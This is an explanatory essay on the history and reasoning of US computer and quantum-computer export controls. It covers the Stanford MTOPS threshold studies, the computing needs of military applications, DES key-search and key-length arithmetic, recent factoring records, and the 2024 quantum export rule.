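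The commercial argument for 7,000 over 5,000 was weak at the time. Makers had sold only a few dozen computers at about that level, for several million dollars each, but the authors expected the price to fall below $1 million within one to three years. The better argument was that a limit of 7,000 would take longer to become obsolete. The authors advised the government to set the threshold near one of the two bounds, depending on how cautious it wanted to be, and to repeat the calculation at least once a year.

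### The study and the 1996 rule

GAO and the House Select Committee (1999) led by Christopher Cox both called the study a key element in the government's decision to relax the controls in January 1996. The 7,000 MTOPS limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 countries is the top of the second range in the table, just below the lower cluster, and the 10,000 MTOPS limit for tier 2 countries is just below the higher cluster. The government thus gave up restricting the applications at 7,000 to 8,000 MTOPS in tier 2, presumably because it had less to fear from South Korea or Brazil than from Russia or China. The Stanford calculation produced a single range for all countries of concern, so the tiers did not come from it.

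The 2,000 MTOPS limit for military buyers in tier 3 does not match any of the four options. It was less than half the lower bound for 1995, so on the study's reasoning a foreign army could have obtained such a computer whatever the United States did. According to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999), the record of a September 1998 hearing, officials told GAO that they had chosen 2,000 to be conservative, but they supplied no documents to explain the choice. There is a case for a limit below the lower bound. Goodman and colleagues allowed that a threshold at the bottom of their range might be useful as a trigger for investigating individual sales more closely, though officials can set such a trigger without knowing how much computing any weapon takes.

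The 7,000 figure also had a source other than military need. The lower cluster of applications began at about 7,000 MTOPS, and a separate estimate happened to give almost the same number, with the lower bound reaching 7,600 in 1997. The Bureau of Export Administration justified the limit by the expected spread of computers, so it could have defended 7,000 without any estimate of what military applications required.

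The same coincidence meant that the limit would be effective only briefly. When the rule took effect, 7,000 MTOPS was 2,200 above the lower bound for that year. By the study's forecast, it would be 600 below the bound in 1997, and export controls could then no longer protect the applications at the bottom of the cluster. The government nevertheless kept the limit until 1999.

### How easily the answer changes

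The forecast depended heavily on the assumption that governments can control a computer for two years after its release, which Goodman and colleagues acknowledged might be too long. Workstation makers often made 70 to 90 percent of a model's lifetime sales in its first two years, so some models might be uncontrollable after only one. If so, they thought, thresholds between 5,000 and 7,000 would still work through 1995 but become increasingly obsolete in 1996. They expected a threshold of 7,000 to last until the end of 1996 or early 1997.

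This seems optimistic. Moving the authors' forecast forward by a year makes the lower bound 4,800 MTOPS in 1995 and 7,600 in 1996, so a limit of 7,000 would have been too low in the year it took effect. The next possible threshold would have been around 10,000, below the higher cluster, and most of the lower cluster would already have been lost. They had no measurements that could settle whether one year or two was correct, and they acknowledged that people would disagree about how much effort to spend on control before calling a machine uncontrollable.

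The military requirements were also uncertain, because they all came from American experience. Goodman and colleagues reported the common claim that scientists with poor hardware develop better models and algorithms to make up for it. They thought this might be true in selected cases, and that it would be extremely difficult to compare Russian or Chinese algorithms with American ones. If the claim holds for an application, it requires less computing power than the study recorded.

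A fairly modest improvement in methods would have mattered. If an application needed 7,500 MTOPS with American methods, a foreign team that could reach the same result in the same time with 36 percent fewer operations would need only 4,800 MTOPS, the lower bound for 1996. The error could also go the other way, since less experienced programmers may get less out of the same machine. The authors regarded the experience of American practitioners as an advantage that other countries could not easily copy.

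The authors also doubted whether MTOPS was the right unit for the requirements, because two computers with the same rating can differ in memory or in whether they can guarantee an answer by a deadline. In a NASA test they cite, slightly over half the programs in a standard set were too big to run on any of the agency's workstations. A threshold in MTOPS can therefore allow the export of a computer that suits a dangerous application and restrict one that does not.

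For the longer term, they therefore proposed that officials list the applications that justified the controls and find out whether a country could carry out each one on uncontrollable computers at a comparable cost, including the extra time and labour. If it could, the application would come off the list. If it could do so only with great effort and uncertainty, the application would stay, because the controls still gave the United States an advantage. Each remaining application would have a profile covering speed, memory, communication between processors and other properties. Officials would look closely at any export that met one of the profiles, but a fast computer with too little memory to meet any of them might be exported freely.

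This proposal fits the purpose of the controls better than a single speed limit does, but the government would need more information than the researchers had been able to collect. It would have to establish several minimum requirements for each application, and the researchers had struggled to establish just one.

### The 1998 follow-up

Goodman and Wolcott repeated the exercise with a new co-author, Patrick Homer, in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998). The Commerce and Defense departments released the study on 4 May 1998 as part of the periodic reviews that President Clinton had ordered in 1993. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer kept the three premises and extended the earlier method. They asked whether the premises still held at the end of the century, and what range of performance thresholds could satisfy them.

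The 1998 study covered military applications in much more detail than the 1995 study. John Young, who had put a transcript of it online, wrote in his announcement, *HPC Report* (Young, 1998), that the study ran to 221 pages and contained short profiles of about 200 projects with performance ratings. The most powerful machine in it was a version of ASCI Red, a computer from the American stockpile stewardship programme, which Young described as off the customary scale.

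The authors concluded that controls on computer hardware were still viable, "although much weaker than in the past". Military applications were plentiful, but it was increasingly difficult to find any that strongly satisfied all three premises: the application had to be extremely important to national security, countries of concern had to be likely to pursue it effectively, and the loss of computers that governments could still control had to set it back severely.

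This is a harder test than the one in the 1995 study, which examined each premise separately. That study found some applications that needed more than 4,200 MTOPS, some countries able to use fast computers, and some computers that governments could control, and it concluded that the premises held. All three findings can be true even if no single application passes every part of the test. Suppose one application needs a very fast computer but only the United States has the expertise to pursue it, while another is within reach of several hostile countries but runs on an office workstation. An export limit would achieve nothing in either case. The 1995 study hinted at this problem when it noted that only the most sophisticated countries of concern were likely to pursue the nuclear and codebreaking work that still needed very fast machines.

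The 1998 study could not examine the adversaries much more closely than the 1995 study had. GAO's Harold Johnson told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that the researchers still considered it a critical issue which countries could use the computers for which military purposes, and that the government had given them little information about it.

On the control side, they described faster and cheaper processors, better connections between them, and an active trade in new and used machines, some of it by mail order. As GAO reports, they also discussed a proposal to rate each computer at the highest performance its owner could reach by upgrading it, instead of its performance when it left the factory. This would have covered a small PowerChallenge that the buyer later filled with processors. It would also have brought many more sales of modest machines under the licensing rules, because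 a machine with two processors would be rated as if it were full.

The Bureau of Export Administration used the release of the new study to defend the 1995 one. It said the 1995 study had correctly predicted that computers above 2,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997. That study had made a much stronger claim, that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable in 1995 and that those of about 7,500 MTOPS would be by 1997.

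William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, gave better evidence for the stronger prediction that September. He told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that firms had sold a few thousand computers rated between 5,000 and 10,000 MTOPS, and hundreds above 10,000. A few thousand is within the range at which manufacturers had said they would lose track of their machines. The figures are therefore consistent with a lower bound of about 7,600 MTOPS, but they do not show how many of the computers exceeded that speed or whether any had reached a country of concern.

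Reinsch also cited both Stanford studies for the view that computing power was a secondary consideration in many military applications. By then the government was preparing to relax the limits again. According to a Georgia Tech listing of *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, the 1998 study provided much of the basis for the 1999 changes. The new civilian limit for tier 3, 12,300 MTOPS, was well above the lower cluster of 1995 and in the middle of the higher one. The 2000 limit of 28,000 MTOPS was nearly twice the top of the higher cluster.

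## Aircraft, submarines, sensors and weather forecasts

The applications clustered near 7,000 and 10,000 MTOPS were individual military projects, and Goodman and colleagues described many of them in 1995. For some projects, they recorded both the computer the engineers used and the least powerful one the engineers thought would have been enough.

| Application | Computer used (MTOPS) | Least judged sufficient (MTOPS) |
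|---|---|---|
| Design of the F-117A stealth fighter | 189 | 0.8 |
| Design of the F-22 fighter | 958 | 189, probably |
| Design of a new strike fighter | 4,864 | 3,485 |
| Underwater acoustics in shallow water | Up to 21,125 | 8,000 to 9,600 |
| Tactical weather forecasts | 10,625 | Over 10,000 |

The strike-fighter figures come from one of the teams working on a combat aircraft for several branches of the armed forces. In the right-hand column, all three aircraft are below the 1995 lower bound of 4,200 MTOPS, but the acoustic and weather work is still above it.

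The gap between the two columns narrows in more recent projects. The F-117A team's computer was more than 200 times as powerful as the one judged sufficient, the F-22 team's about five times and the strike-fighter team's 1.4 times. The military forecasters considered their machine barely adequate. The problems got harder over the years, which may explain much of the narrowing. But engineers also tend to want a faster computer than the one they have until the aircraft is finished, which would produce the same pattern. If this affected their answers, the study overstated the needs of current projects most, which were the ones that supported a threshold.

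### Designing a stealth aircraft

A stealth aircraft reflects so little radar energy back to the transmitter that an enemy detects it too late to act. In the mid-1970s Denys Overholser, an engineer at Lockheed, read a translated Soviet physics paper and realised that he could calculate an aircraft's radar reflections before it was built. According to Lockheed Martin's obituary *Denys Overholser* (2026), this insight led to Echo 1, the computer program that shaped the F-117A. The F-117 Stealth Fighter Association's *Project Harvey* attributes Lockheed's victory over Northrop in a 1976 competition partly to this program, because Northrop had nothing like it.

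The program was clearly important, but the computer's speed seems to have mattered much less. Senior computational scientists at Lockheed estimated that a VAX-11/780, a minicomputer rated at 0.8 MTOPS, would just have met their requirements.

The shape of the F-117A gives some reason to doubt this. The aircraft consists of flat panels that meet at sharp angles. DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that sponsored the early work, and *How the Skunk Works Fielded Stealth* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1992) both attribute the panels to a limit in Echo 1, which could calculate in only two dimensions. If a faster computer would have removed that limit, 0.8 MTOPS was enough only for an angular aircraft, and a smooth one would have needed more. Goodman and colleagues rejected as a myth the similar explanation that the computers of the time were too weak to optimise radar reflections and aerodynamics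 together. They attributed the panels to the frequencies of the radars that the aircraft had to evade. These accounts are compatible if the limit in Echo 1 came from its mathematics and not from the machine that ran it, but none of them establishes whether it did.

The F-22 was a harder problem because it had to win air battles as well as evade a greater variety of radars. Its designers used a Cray Y-MP. Goodman and colleagues chose the F-22 to illustrate what they meant by a minimum requirement. They say that the older IBM mainframe could probably have done the job, and that the Cray was more economical. But in the next paragraph they say that nobody could design such an aircraft without a high-performance computer, because lesser equipment could not run the detailed three-dimensional simulations. Both statements can be true only if the IBM counts as a high-performance computer. It was rated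 at 189 MTOPS, just under the 1991 limit of 195.

### A computer from the wrong decade

The F-117A entry also contains a factual error. Goodman and colleagues date the design to between 1978 and 1980 and identify the computer as an IBM 3090/250. But IBM announced the 3090 series on 12 February 1985, according to the product report *IBM 3090* (1985), and planned the first deliveries for that November. Lockheed had received the aircraft's development contract in November 1978 and flown it 31 months later, and the aircraft had reached initial operational capability in October 1983.

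The model number makes the discrepancy larger. The only model 250 listed in Datapro Research's *IBM ES/3090 Series* (1989) is the 250S, which IBM announced in October 1988, a month before the Pentagon publicly confirmed that the F-117A existed.

Lockheed's engineers therefore cannot have designed the original aircraft on the machine the study names. Perhaps they remembered a mainframe that the company bought later, or one they used for later changes to the aircraft. The researchers would not have noticed such a mistake, because the wrong machine's rating was as exact as the right one's. An IBM mainframe from the late 1970s would presumably have been rated below 189.

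The F-117A's implications for export policy are the same despite the error, since 189 MTOPS was already far too low to control. But the error weakens the other figures that depend on people's memories, such as the 0.8 MTOPS estimate, which is a judgement about work done some 15 years earlier. The study also says that a team competing to design the bomber that became the B-2 used the same IBM mainframe, and that no smaller computer would have been effective. For projects under way in 1995, engineers only had to name the machine they were using, so those entries in the middle column of the table are probably sound, but the minimum requirements for the same projects were still guesses.

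### How long a designer can wait

Most design work has no natural deadline, so the minimum computing power it needs depends on how long the designers will wait. Goodman and colleagues explain that long runs leave expensive people and facilities idle, so an American contractor may save money by buying a Cray.

The computing power a military project needs depends partly on how much delay its users will accept. In one project in the study, the US Navy was developing ways to detect submarines without listening for them. A typical calculation ran overnight on a parallel computer of roughly 2,000 to 4,600 MTOPS. A cluster of workstations could do the same job in up to two weeks, with some loss of accuracy. The study calls this unacceptable "by U.S. standards", but another navy might accept it.

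Armour designers were already used to long computing times. On a Cray 2 of 1,098 MTOPS, one simulation of a projectile striking advanced armour took about 200 hours, and a full analysis of one candidate armour took up to 14,000 hours, or about 19 months. Anyone could obtain a computer that powerful by 1995, so an export limit could only have prevented foreign designers from completing these calculations faster than a Cray 2 could.

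The design of quieter submarines is the best case for controls on this kind of work. American engineers used a Cray C916, rated at 21,125 MTOPS, to simulate how sound travels through a submarine's structure and the surrounding water. Each run took 10 to 20 hours, and they needed at least 2,000 runs. On one Cray, 2,000 runs would take 20,000 to 40,000 hours, or about 2.3 to 4.6 years of continuous running. A computer ten times slower would need 23 to 46 years, and the submarine would be obsolete by then.

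The calculation can also start from the delay. If running time falls in proportion to the MTOPS rating, the rating S needed to finish within D hours is

S = 21,125 × (number of runs × hours per run on the Cray) / D.

A navy that allows ten years (87,600 hours) for the computation needs a computer of about 4,800 to 9,600 MTOPS, and one that allows five years needs twice that. The lower ten-year figure is close to the performance the study forecast would be uncontrollable in 1996. Whether an export limit could protect this application therefore depended on how long the other navy was willing to wait, which nobody had estimated.

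Goodman and colleagues saw little chance that another country could repeat the programme on uncontrollable machines, because the simulation ran very inefficiently when divided among many processors. This reason applies to a single run, which would take four to eight days on a computer ten times slower than the Cray. A navy with ten such computers could work on ten runs at once and finish as soon as the Americans did with one Cray, provided that no run needed the results of an earlier one. Goodman and colleagues do not say whether any did. If each run tested a change based on the results of the previous one, the extra computers would help much less.

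### When a late answer is useless

The Navy was developing an infrared system to detect anti-ship missiles such as the Russian Sunburn, which manoeuvres while flying fast just above the water. The system had to pick out the missile from the sensor data in time for the ship to respond. Goodman and colleagues expected it to need a computer of about 13,000 MTOPS and thought that 7,400 might be minimally sufficient.

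This minimum is firmer than those for aircraft design, because the missile's speed sets the deadline and no budget or management decision can extend it. Such real-time tasks account for most of the demanding requirements in the study. Nearly all the military operations examined needed at least 7,000 MTOPS, and most needed more than 10,000. A mobile radar for defence against ballistic missiles used four computers of 5,152 MTOPS each to find and track several fast targets and direct fire at them. Processing data from a planned set of underwater microphones, towed behind a ship in several lines, would require at least 120,000 MTOPS, more than any computer then available for use at sea could provide.

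Real-time work does not always need a fast computer. American forces struggled to find Iraq's mobile Scud launchers during the 1991 Gulf War, and afterward the Air Force began building a system to pass satellite warnings of missile launches to commanders. Its central computers were three servers of 1,700 MTOPS and 14 workstations of 300 MTOPS. The deadline was strict, but the amount of data was evidently manageable.

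The computing power needed to meet a deadline also depends on how good the answer has to be. The Air Force had recently replaced the radar processor in its AWACS surveillance aircraft, going from 600 million simple operations per second to about 12 billion floating-point operations per second. Crews had done useful work with the old processor, and the new one was meant to help them detect more targets with fewer false alarms. Drones could already map a strip of ground one to five kilometres wide by radar with computers of up to about 10,000 MTOPS, while a planned drone that would cover a 50-kilometre strip needed about 80,000 MTOPS. Both process their images in real time, but an adversary willing to accept a narrower strip would need a less powerful computer.

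### Weather forecasts

Weather forecasting has a looser deadline, since a forecast for tomorrow is useful if it arrives today. The computing power it needs depends mainly on how finely the program divides the atmosphere into a grid, because it calculates how conditions change at each point. Goodman and colleagues reported that a workstation of about 200 MTOPS could run a typical global model with points 120 kilometres apart. Military planners wanted tactical forecasts with points 45 kilometres apart, which required over 10,000 MTOPS.

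As a rule of thumb, halving the distance between points multiplies the arithmetic by eight, because the grid has four times as many points and the time steps must be half as long. Going from 45 kilometres to 5 would therefore take about 700 times as much work for the same area and period. The Air Force could already produce special forecasts at 5 kilometres on its existing computers, because they covered a shorter period and so avoided most of this extra work. The services hoped to make ten-day forecasts at that resolution routinely with a machine of well over 100,000 MTOPS.

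The 10,000 MTOPS figure is therefore the speed needed for one combination of detail, area and forecast period that American commanders had come to expect. It is also close to the rating of the computer the forecasters already owned, a Cray C90 at 10,625 MTOPS. The study does not report what a commander could have done with a forecast from a computer half as fast, which an official would need to know to judge the harm from an export.

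Controlling computer exports for weather forecasting was awkward because military and civilian forecasters use the same basic techniques. A foreign weather service with a legitimate reason to buy a fast computer could pass its forecasts to the air force, which would not need to move the machine or break into it.

### Memory, connections and size

Several applications in the study depended on properties that the MTOPS rating leaves out. American engineers modelled turbulent water flowing past submarine hulls to find design changes that would make the submarines quieter. The model needed at least 128 million 64-bit words of memory, or about one gigabyte, which was a lot in 1995. Memory also often mattered more than processor speed in simulating how a missile separates from the aircraft carrying it. American engineers ran those simulations on computers rated from 1,153 to 21,125 MTOPS.

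The connections between processors can matter just as much. K. W. Johnson and four colleagues ran a weather model on up to 16 linked IBM workstations of about 40 MTOPS each (*Monthly Weather Review*, 1994, cited by Goodman and colleagues). The 16 workstations had about 640 MTOPS in total, compared with 500 for one Cray Y-MP processor, but they took four times as long to run the model. Neighbouring parts of the atmosphere affect each other, so the workstations had to exchange data, and an ordinary office network could not carry it fast enough. Johnson's team estimated that even with connections 100 times faster, the cluster would reach only half the Cray's performance.

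Software can sometimes make up for slow hardware. American forces preparing for the Gulf War ran most of their communications network on workstations of about 20 and 53 MTOPS. The network was inadequate in late 1990 but worked efficiently by the ground attack in February 1991, entirely because of better software.

On an aircraft, the computer also has to be small, light and sturdy. Each of the two computers planned for the F-22's electronics was rated at about 9,000 MTOPS, more than nine times the rating of the Cray that engineers had used to design the aircraft. A foreign air force could not replace them with a roomful of workstations, because an aircraft has only a few kilowatts of electricity to spare and vibration can break the connections between machines. One computer under development for surveillance aircraft and drones delivered about 8,000 MTOPS per cubic foot. The export rules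 gave it the same rating as a machine many times its size that could not be used on an aircraft.

### What computing could not supply

Goodman and colleagues found that more than two thirds of the weapons development applications with available data could run on computers below the lower bound of controllability. They put about five percent in the lower cluster and a smaller number at 10,000 MTOPS or more. The lower cluster contained about ten applications if the five percent refers to the remaining third of the roughly 600, or about 30 if it refers to the whole set. Either number is too small to give much support to a limit of 7,000 MTOPS, particularly since they wrote of weapons development in general that "no clear lower performance bound is apparent".

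They did name a few exceptions, including acoustic sensors and automatic target-recognition software. They said that nobody could develop these on a computer below 20,000 MTOPS and that the work was not readily adaptable to clusters. But in their own descriptions of this work, they put the absolute minimum for modelling sound over the seabed in shallow water at 8,000 to 9,600 MTOPS, and said that engineers could convert the target-recognition work to run on very large clusters of workstations.

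Computing was not the main obstacle to several of these weapons. Goodman and colleagues judged that a country trying to build a stealth aircraft would have more trouble with advanced composite materials than with computers. They thought the same of stealthy cruise missiles, which need fewer calculations because they are smaller. A country that wanted quieter submarines would also need new materials and computer-controlled machine tools.

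The history of the F-117A supports this judgement. CSET's *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* traces American work on radar-absorbing materials back to the Second World War, long before Echo 1. Once Lockheed had a shape that worked, its engineers spent years on parts that could still make the aircraft detectable. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the four probes that measure airspeed took about three years to design because their tips could not carry the usual radar-absorbing coating. A supplier needed ten months to design a nickel-alloy exhaust that flattened and cooled the hot gas. For the openings in front of the infrared sensors, Lockheed first tried sheets of gallium arsenide at $500,000 each, then settled on a fine steel mesh after a technician broke one of the sheets. Goodman and colleagues pointed out that governments might still be able to control this kind of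 manufacturing technology after they had lost control of the computers.

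## Codebreaking, from DES keys to quantum computers

A codebreaker who has an intercepted message and knows which cipher produced it needs mainly computation, not composite materials or test explosions, so limiting computers should hinder codebreaking more than aircraft design. For the simplest kind of attack, officials could also calculate from the cipher alone how much computation is needed, without asking engineers for the minimum they thought they would need.

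### Counting keys

A cipher scrambles a message according to a secret number called the key, and anyone who has the key can unscramble it. In a brute-force search, the codebreaker tries one key after another until the message becomes readable. A key of k bits (binary digits) can take 2^k values, and on average the right one turns up halfway through. A machine that tests r keys per second therefore needs on average

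t = 2^(k − 1) / r seconds.

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977 for unclassified data, uses 56-bit keys, of which there are about 7.2 × 10^16. Most American software for export in the mid-1990s used 40-bit keys, which number about 1.1 × 10^12. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a DES key takes 65,536 times as long to find as a 40-bit one.

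American officials had claimed that governments could not decrypt DES messages, or that decrypting a single message would occupy a multimillion-dollar network of computers for months. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, built a machine to disprove this. The machine was an ordinary personal computer connected to a large array of custom chips, and it took less than a year and under $250,000 to build. In July 1998 it won a public contest by finding a DES key in 56 hours. A network of tens of thousands of computers had set the previous record of 39 days.

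EFF gives the machine's speed as more than 88 billion keys per second, while Rambus' *DES Key Search*, a page about the project, gives it as more than 92 billion. At 90 billion, the machine would take 9.3 days to try every DES key, 4.6 days on average to find the right one, and 12 seconds to try every 40-bit key. EFF was lucky in the contest, because its machine could have tried only about a quarter of the DES keys in 56 hours.

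Key search had the best-defined computing requirement of any military application in the Stanford studies. The cipher determines the number of possible keys, so the deadline determines how many keys per second the codebreaker must test.

### Why the sum gave no limit for computers

Suppose a government wants to stop an adversary from finding a DES key in an average of one day or less. The adversary would need to test 2^55 keys in 86,400 seconds, or about 417 billion per second. To turn this rate into an export threshold, officials would have to specify what kind of computer reaches it.

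In *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (1996), Blaze, Diffie and five other cryptographers and computer scientists from companies and universities give speeds and prices for three kinds of hardware on sale or within reach in late 1995. Their figures imply the following for the one-day deadline.

| Hardware | Keys per second, each | Number needed | Price of the parts |
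|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 30,000 | 14 million | $28 billion |
| Chip that the buyer can program | 30 million | 14,000 | $2.8 million |
| Custom chip | 200 million | 2,100 | $21,000 |

The prices leave out design and assembly, which add a great deal to the cost of custom chips. Blaze and colleagues estimated that $300,000 worth of custom chips would find a DES key in three hours on average. EFF spent almost as much on a machine that would have taken 37 times as long. According to Rambus, most of EFF's money went to one-time research and design, so a second machine would have cost much less.

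The requirement of 417 billion keys per second is exact, but it does not correspond to any particular number of MTOPS. Personal computers would have needed an enormous total rating to reach it, while a small box of custom chips could reach it without being able to run ordinary programs such as weather forecasts. The processors also do not have to be in the same machine, because each can search its own share of the keys independently until one finds the right key. The linked workstations that ran a weather model four times more slowly than a Cray processor would have lost almost no speed on a key search. EFF's machine had more than 37,000 search units, each of which tested only about 2.5 million keys per second.

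An adversary could therefore reach the necessary speed by combining parts that were each far below any export limit. Goodman and colleagues concluded this in 1995, when they judged that cryptology could no longer be a basis for a control threshold. They added that even a country with limited means could achieve a good deal if its goals were also limited, such as reading one cipher system of one foreign country.

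Their judgement is sound for brute-force search, but their evidence does not support it for all codebreaking. In the body of the study they say that some codebreaking programs divide easily among processors, but in their conclusions they extend this to cryptologic applications generally. The US National Security Agency, which breaks codes for the American government, used some of the most powerful computers in existence. That may be because it had problems that do not divide well, or simply because it had a great many messages to read. Outsiders cannot tell which, because its methods are secret.

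### Limiting the keys instead

The US government also used this arithmetic to limit exports of encryption. Computer export limits are meant to slow foreign codebreakers, whereas a limit on the length of exported keys keeps foreign messages easy for the government to read. The key limit is easier to calculate because the government knows how fast its own computers are and does not have to estimate the speed of foreign ones. In late 1995, American companies could generally export mass-market encryption software only with 40-bit keys. Longer keys needed case-by-case approval, which the government had given for DES in some financial uses.

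Blaze and colleagues calculated how long attackers with different budgets would take to find a key.

| Budget and hardware | 40-bit key | 56-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| $400, programmable chip | 5 hours | 38 years |
| $10,000, programmable chips | 12 minutes | 556 days |
| $300,000, custom chips | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours |
| $10 million, custom chips | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes |
| $300 million, custom chips | 0.0002 seconds | 12 seconds |

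An attacker did not even need the $400. Two French graduate students had recently found a 40-bit key in a few days using their school's idle computers.

On these figures, 40 bits was a poor choice even for a government that wanted to read foreign messages, because nearly everyone else could read them too. A longer key could have kept out small attackers while still letting a well-funded agency in. At 68 bits, an agency with $300 million would need about 14 hours to find a key, and a small business with $10,000 would need some 6,000 years. But an agency that wants thousands of keys a day cannot spend 14 hours on each, which may be one reason officials insisted on shorter keys.

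No key length could have given the agency much of an advantage over a rich rival. With the same chips, $300 million buys only 30 times the speed that $10 million does, and adding five bits to the key cancels that gain. At 68 bits, the company with $10 million would find a key in about 17 days. Although the limit on key length rested on a clear calculation, no value was satisfactory, because the government wanted a cipher that it could break but other well-funded attackers could not.

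Blaze and colleagues calculated how long a key users needed. A 75-bit key has 19 more bits than a DES key, which multiplies the search time by 524,288. The agency's search would then take about 70 days instead of 12 seconds, and the large company's would take six years instead of six minutes, so they recommended at least 75 bits for protection at the time. For new systems, they assumed that the computing power available for a given price doubles every 18 months. That gives about 13 doublings over 20 years, which they rounded up to 14 extra bits, and they recommended at least 90 bits. Users had little reason to avoid longer keys, since encrypting with a 128-bit key typically takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit one.

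Foreign buyers could also get DES from suppliers outside the United States. A December 1997 count cited by EFF found it in 281 foreign encryption products and 466 American ones. In the terms of the Stanford studies, the 40-bit limit was well below the lower bound of controllability. In January 2000 the Commerce Department gave up most of its limits on key length.

### Better methods

All of these figures hold only if the attacker has no method faster than brute force. Blaze and colleagues warned that cryptographers consider it rash to assume this, and that many would recommend keys at least twice as long as those needed to resist brute force alone. A clever attack reduces the computation needed, sometimes enormously, and nobody can tell by looking at a cipher whether one exists.

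Better programming sped up even brute-force search. EFF (1999) reported that the EFF machine and nearly 100,000 personal computers found a DES key in 22 hours and 15 minutes in January 1999, and were testing 245 billion keys per second when they found it. If the machine contributed about 90 billion of these, the personal computers tested roughly 1.6 million keys per second each. That is about 50 times the rate that Blaze and colleagues' figures imply for a personal computer in 1995. By their rule, three years of hardware progress would account for a factor of about four, and better programs presumably account for most of the rest.

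Shortcuts matter most for public-key ciphers, which let people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. Blaze and colleagues noted that every known cipher of this type was open to shortcuts and so needed keys at least ten times as long as the ones in their calculations. The best known is RSA, whose public key contains a large number made by multiplying two primes. Anyone who can factor that number back into the two primes can read the messages.

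The public record for factoring such a number had stood at 829 bits since 2020, then was broken twice in September 2026. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that Eric Lu of the company Cognition reached 862 bits on 3 September with its AI coding agent, Devin, and that Stephen Weis of the AI company Anthropic reached 896 bits on 19 September with its model Claude. Both used idle machines. Weis concluded that 1,024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations that own large numbers of data-centre graphics processors.

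If factoring required a brute-force search for the smaller prime, which has about half as many bits as the number itself, going from 829 to 896 bits would have multiplied the work by 2^33.5, or about 12 billion. The usual formula for the best published method on ordinary computers makes the effort of factoring a number N roughly proportional to

exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

By this formula, the 896-bit number took only about seven times as much work as the 829-bit one, and a 1,024-bit number would take about 30 times as much work as the 896-bit one. The September records did not change the formula, since the AI agents had adapted existing software to newer hardware. The agents reduced the time and expertise a factoring project takes, but an estimate in MTOPS includes neither.

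The attack on HAWK was a mathematical advance. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. It was designed to withstand quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 Anthropic announced, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the announcement. It was not yet in use, so the attack exposed no real messages.

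Cryptographers measure strength in bits, so halving it reduces the attacker's work to its square root. An attack that should take 2^128 steps would then take 2^64. At 90 billion steps per second, the speed of EFF's 1998 machine, that cuts the time from about 10^20 years to six and a half years. No plausible improvement in hardware could have made such a difference. An official who had based a computer threshold on HAWK's supposed strength would have had to discard the threshold immediately, but would not have known to do so if a foreign agency had found the attack and kept it secret.

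### The quantum computer rule of 2024

Governments have since returned to controlling machines, now quantum computers, which barely exist yet. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1, and it can solve a few kinds of problem in far fewer steps than any known method on an ordinary computer. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that factoring is one of these problems, so a large enough quantum computer could break RSA.

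According to Lawfare, the US Commerce Department proposed an export control category for quantum computers in 2021, but disagreements between agencies and fear of damaging American research delayed it. On 6 September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule that applies to a quantum computer that reaches any of the following combinations.

| Physical qubits | Highest error rate at which the control applies |
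|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 0.01% |
| 100 to 199 | 0.1% |
| 200 to 349 | 0.2% |
| 350 to 499 | 0.3% |
| 500 to 699 | 0.4% |
| 700 to 1,099 | 0.5% |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 0.6% |
| 2,000 or more | Any |

A physical qubit is a single device, and engineers can combine many of them to make a more reliable logical qubit. The rule counts only working qubits that the machine can fully control and connect with one another. The error rate is the average for a basic operation on two neighbouring qubits. The rule does not cover quantum annealers, which are a more specialised type of machine.

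BIS used both qubit count and error rate because neither is informative alone. A small machine with excellent qubits may be easier to enlarge than a big one with poor qubits. In this respect the rule is better than a limit in MTOPS and resembles the profiles of several properties that Goodman and colleagues recommended in 1995. The steps in the table produce some odd results. For example, a machine with 99 qubits and an error rate of 0.05% is not controlled, but one more qubit of the same quality would bring it under the rule.

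The Stanford profiles, however, were supposed to start from a military application, and BIS names none for these limits. It explains that a near-term generation of machines will reach 34 qubits at the specified error rates, and that this represents "a high level of technological sophistication". The explanation does not mention codebreaking. Officials reasoned in much the same way in 1988, when they took the Cray-1 as their yardstick for a supercomputer. BIS similarly derived its limit for the refrigerators that cool quantum computers from the models already on the market. It acknowledged that the line between refrigerators for basic research and those for building larger machines "is not clear-cut".

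Exporters need a licence for every destination unless an exception applies, and one exception covers countries with equivalent controls. BIS presumes that it will approve sales to a group of close partners and refuse them to countries of concern. However, it lets companies in the United States share controlled quantum technology with employees from countries of concern, as long as they report it every year. More than half of the relevant American degrees go to temporary residents, and BIS thought that losing such people would be "devastating" to progress in the field.

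### Governments that would not explain

Several other governments had adopted the same limits earlier in 2024. Slashdot's *Multiple Nations Enact Mysterious Export Controls On Quantum Computers* (2024), a summary of reporting by the magazine New Scientist, names France, Spain and the Netherlands. The European Commission said that members were free to set their own controls, so the limits were not copied from a European Union regulation. New Scientist asked dozens of countries for the scientific basis of the limits and learned that it was secret on national security grounds. Britain, which had the same limits, refused to give the magazine its reasons, as PC Gamer's *Multiple governments around the world have secretly agreed to restrict the export* also reports. Canada had the same limits too, and the French embassy said that France's limits came from several years of multilateral negotiations.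 The American press release likewise refers to "broad technical agreement" among partners.

The agreement explains why the numbers are identical, but not why officials chose 34. Christopher Monroe, a physicist who co-founded the quantum computing company IonQ, guessed in the original New Scientist article that 34 qubits might be the point at which an ordinary computer can no longer simulate a quantum one. He did not think this would justify the limit, because a quantum computer that is impossible to simulate can still be useless.

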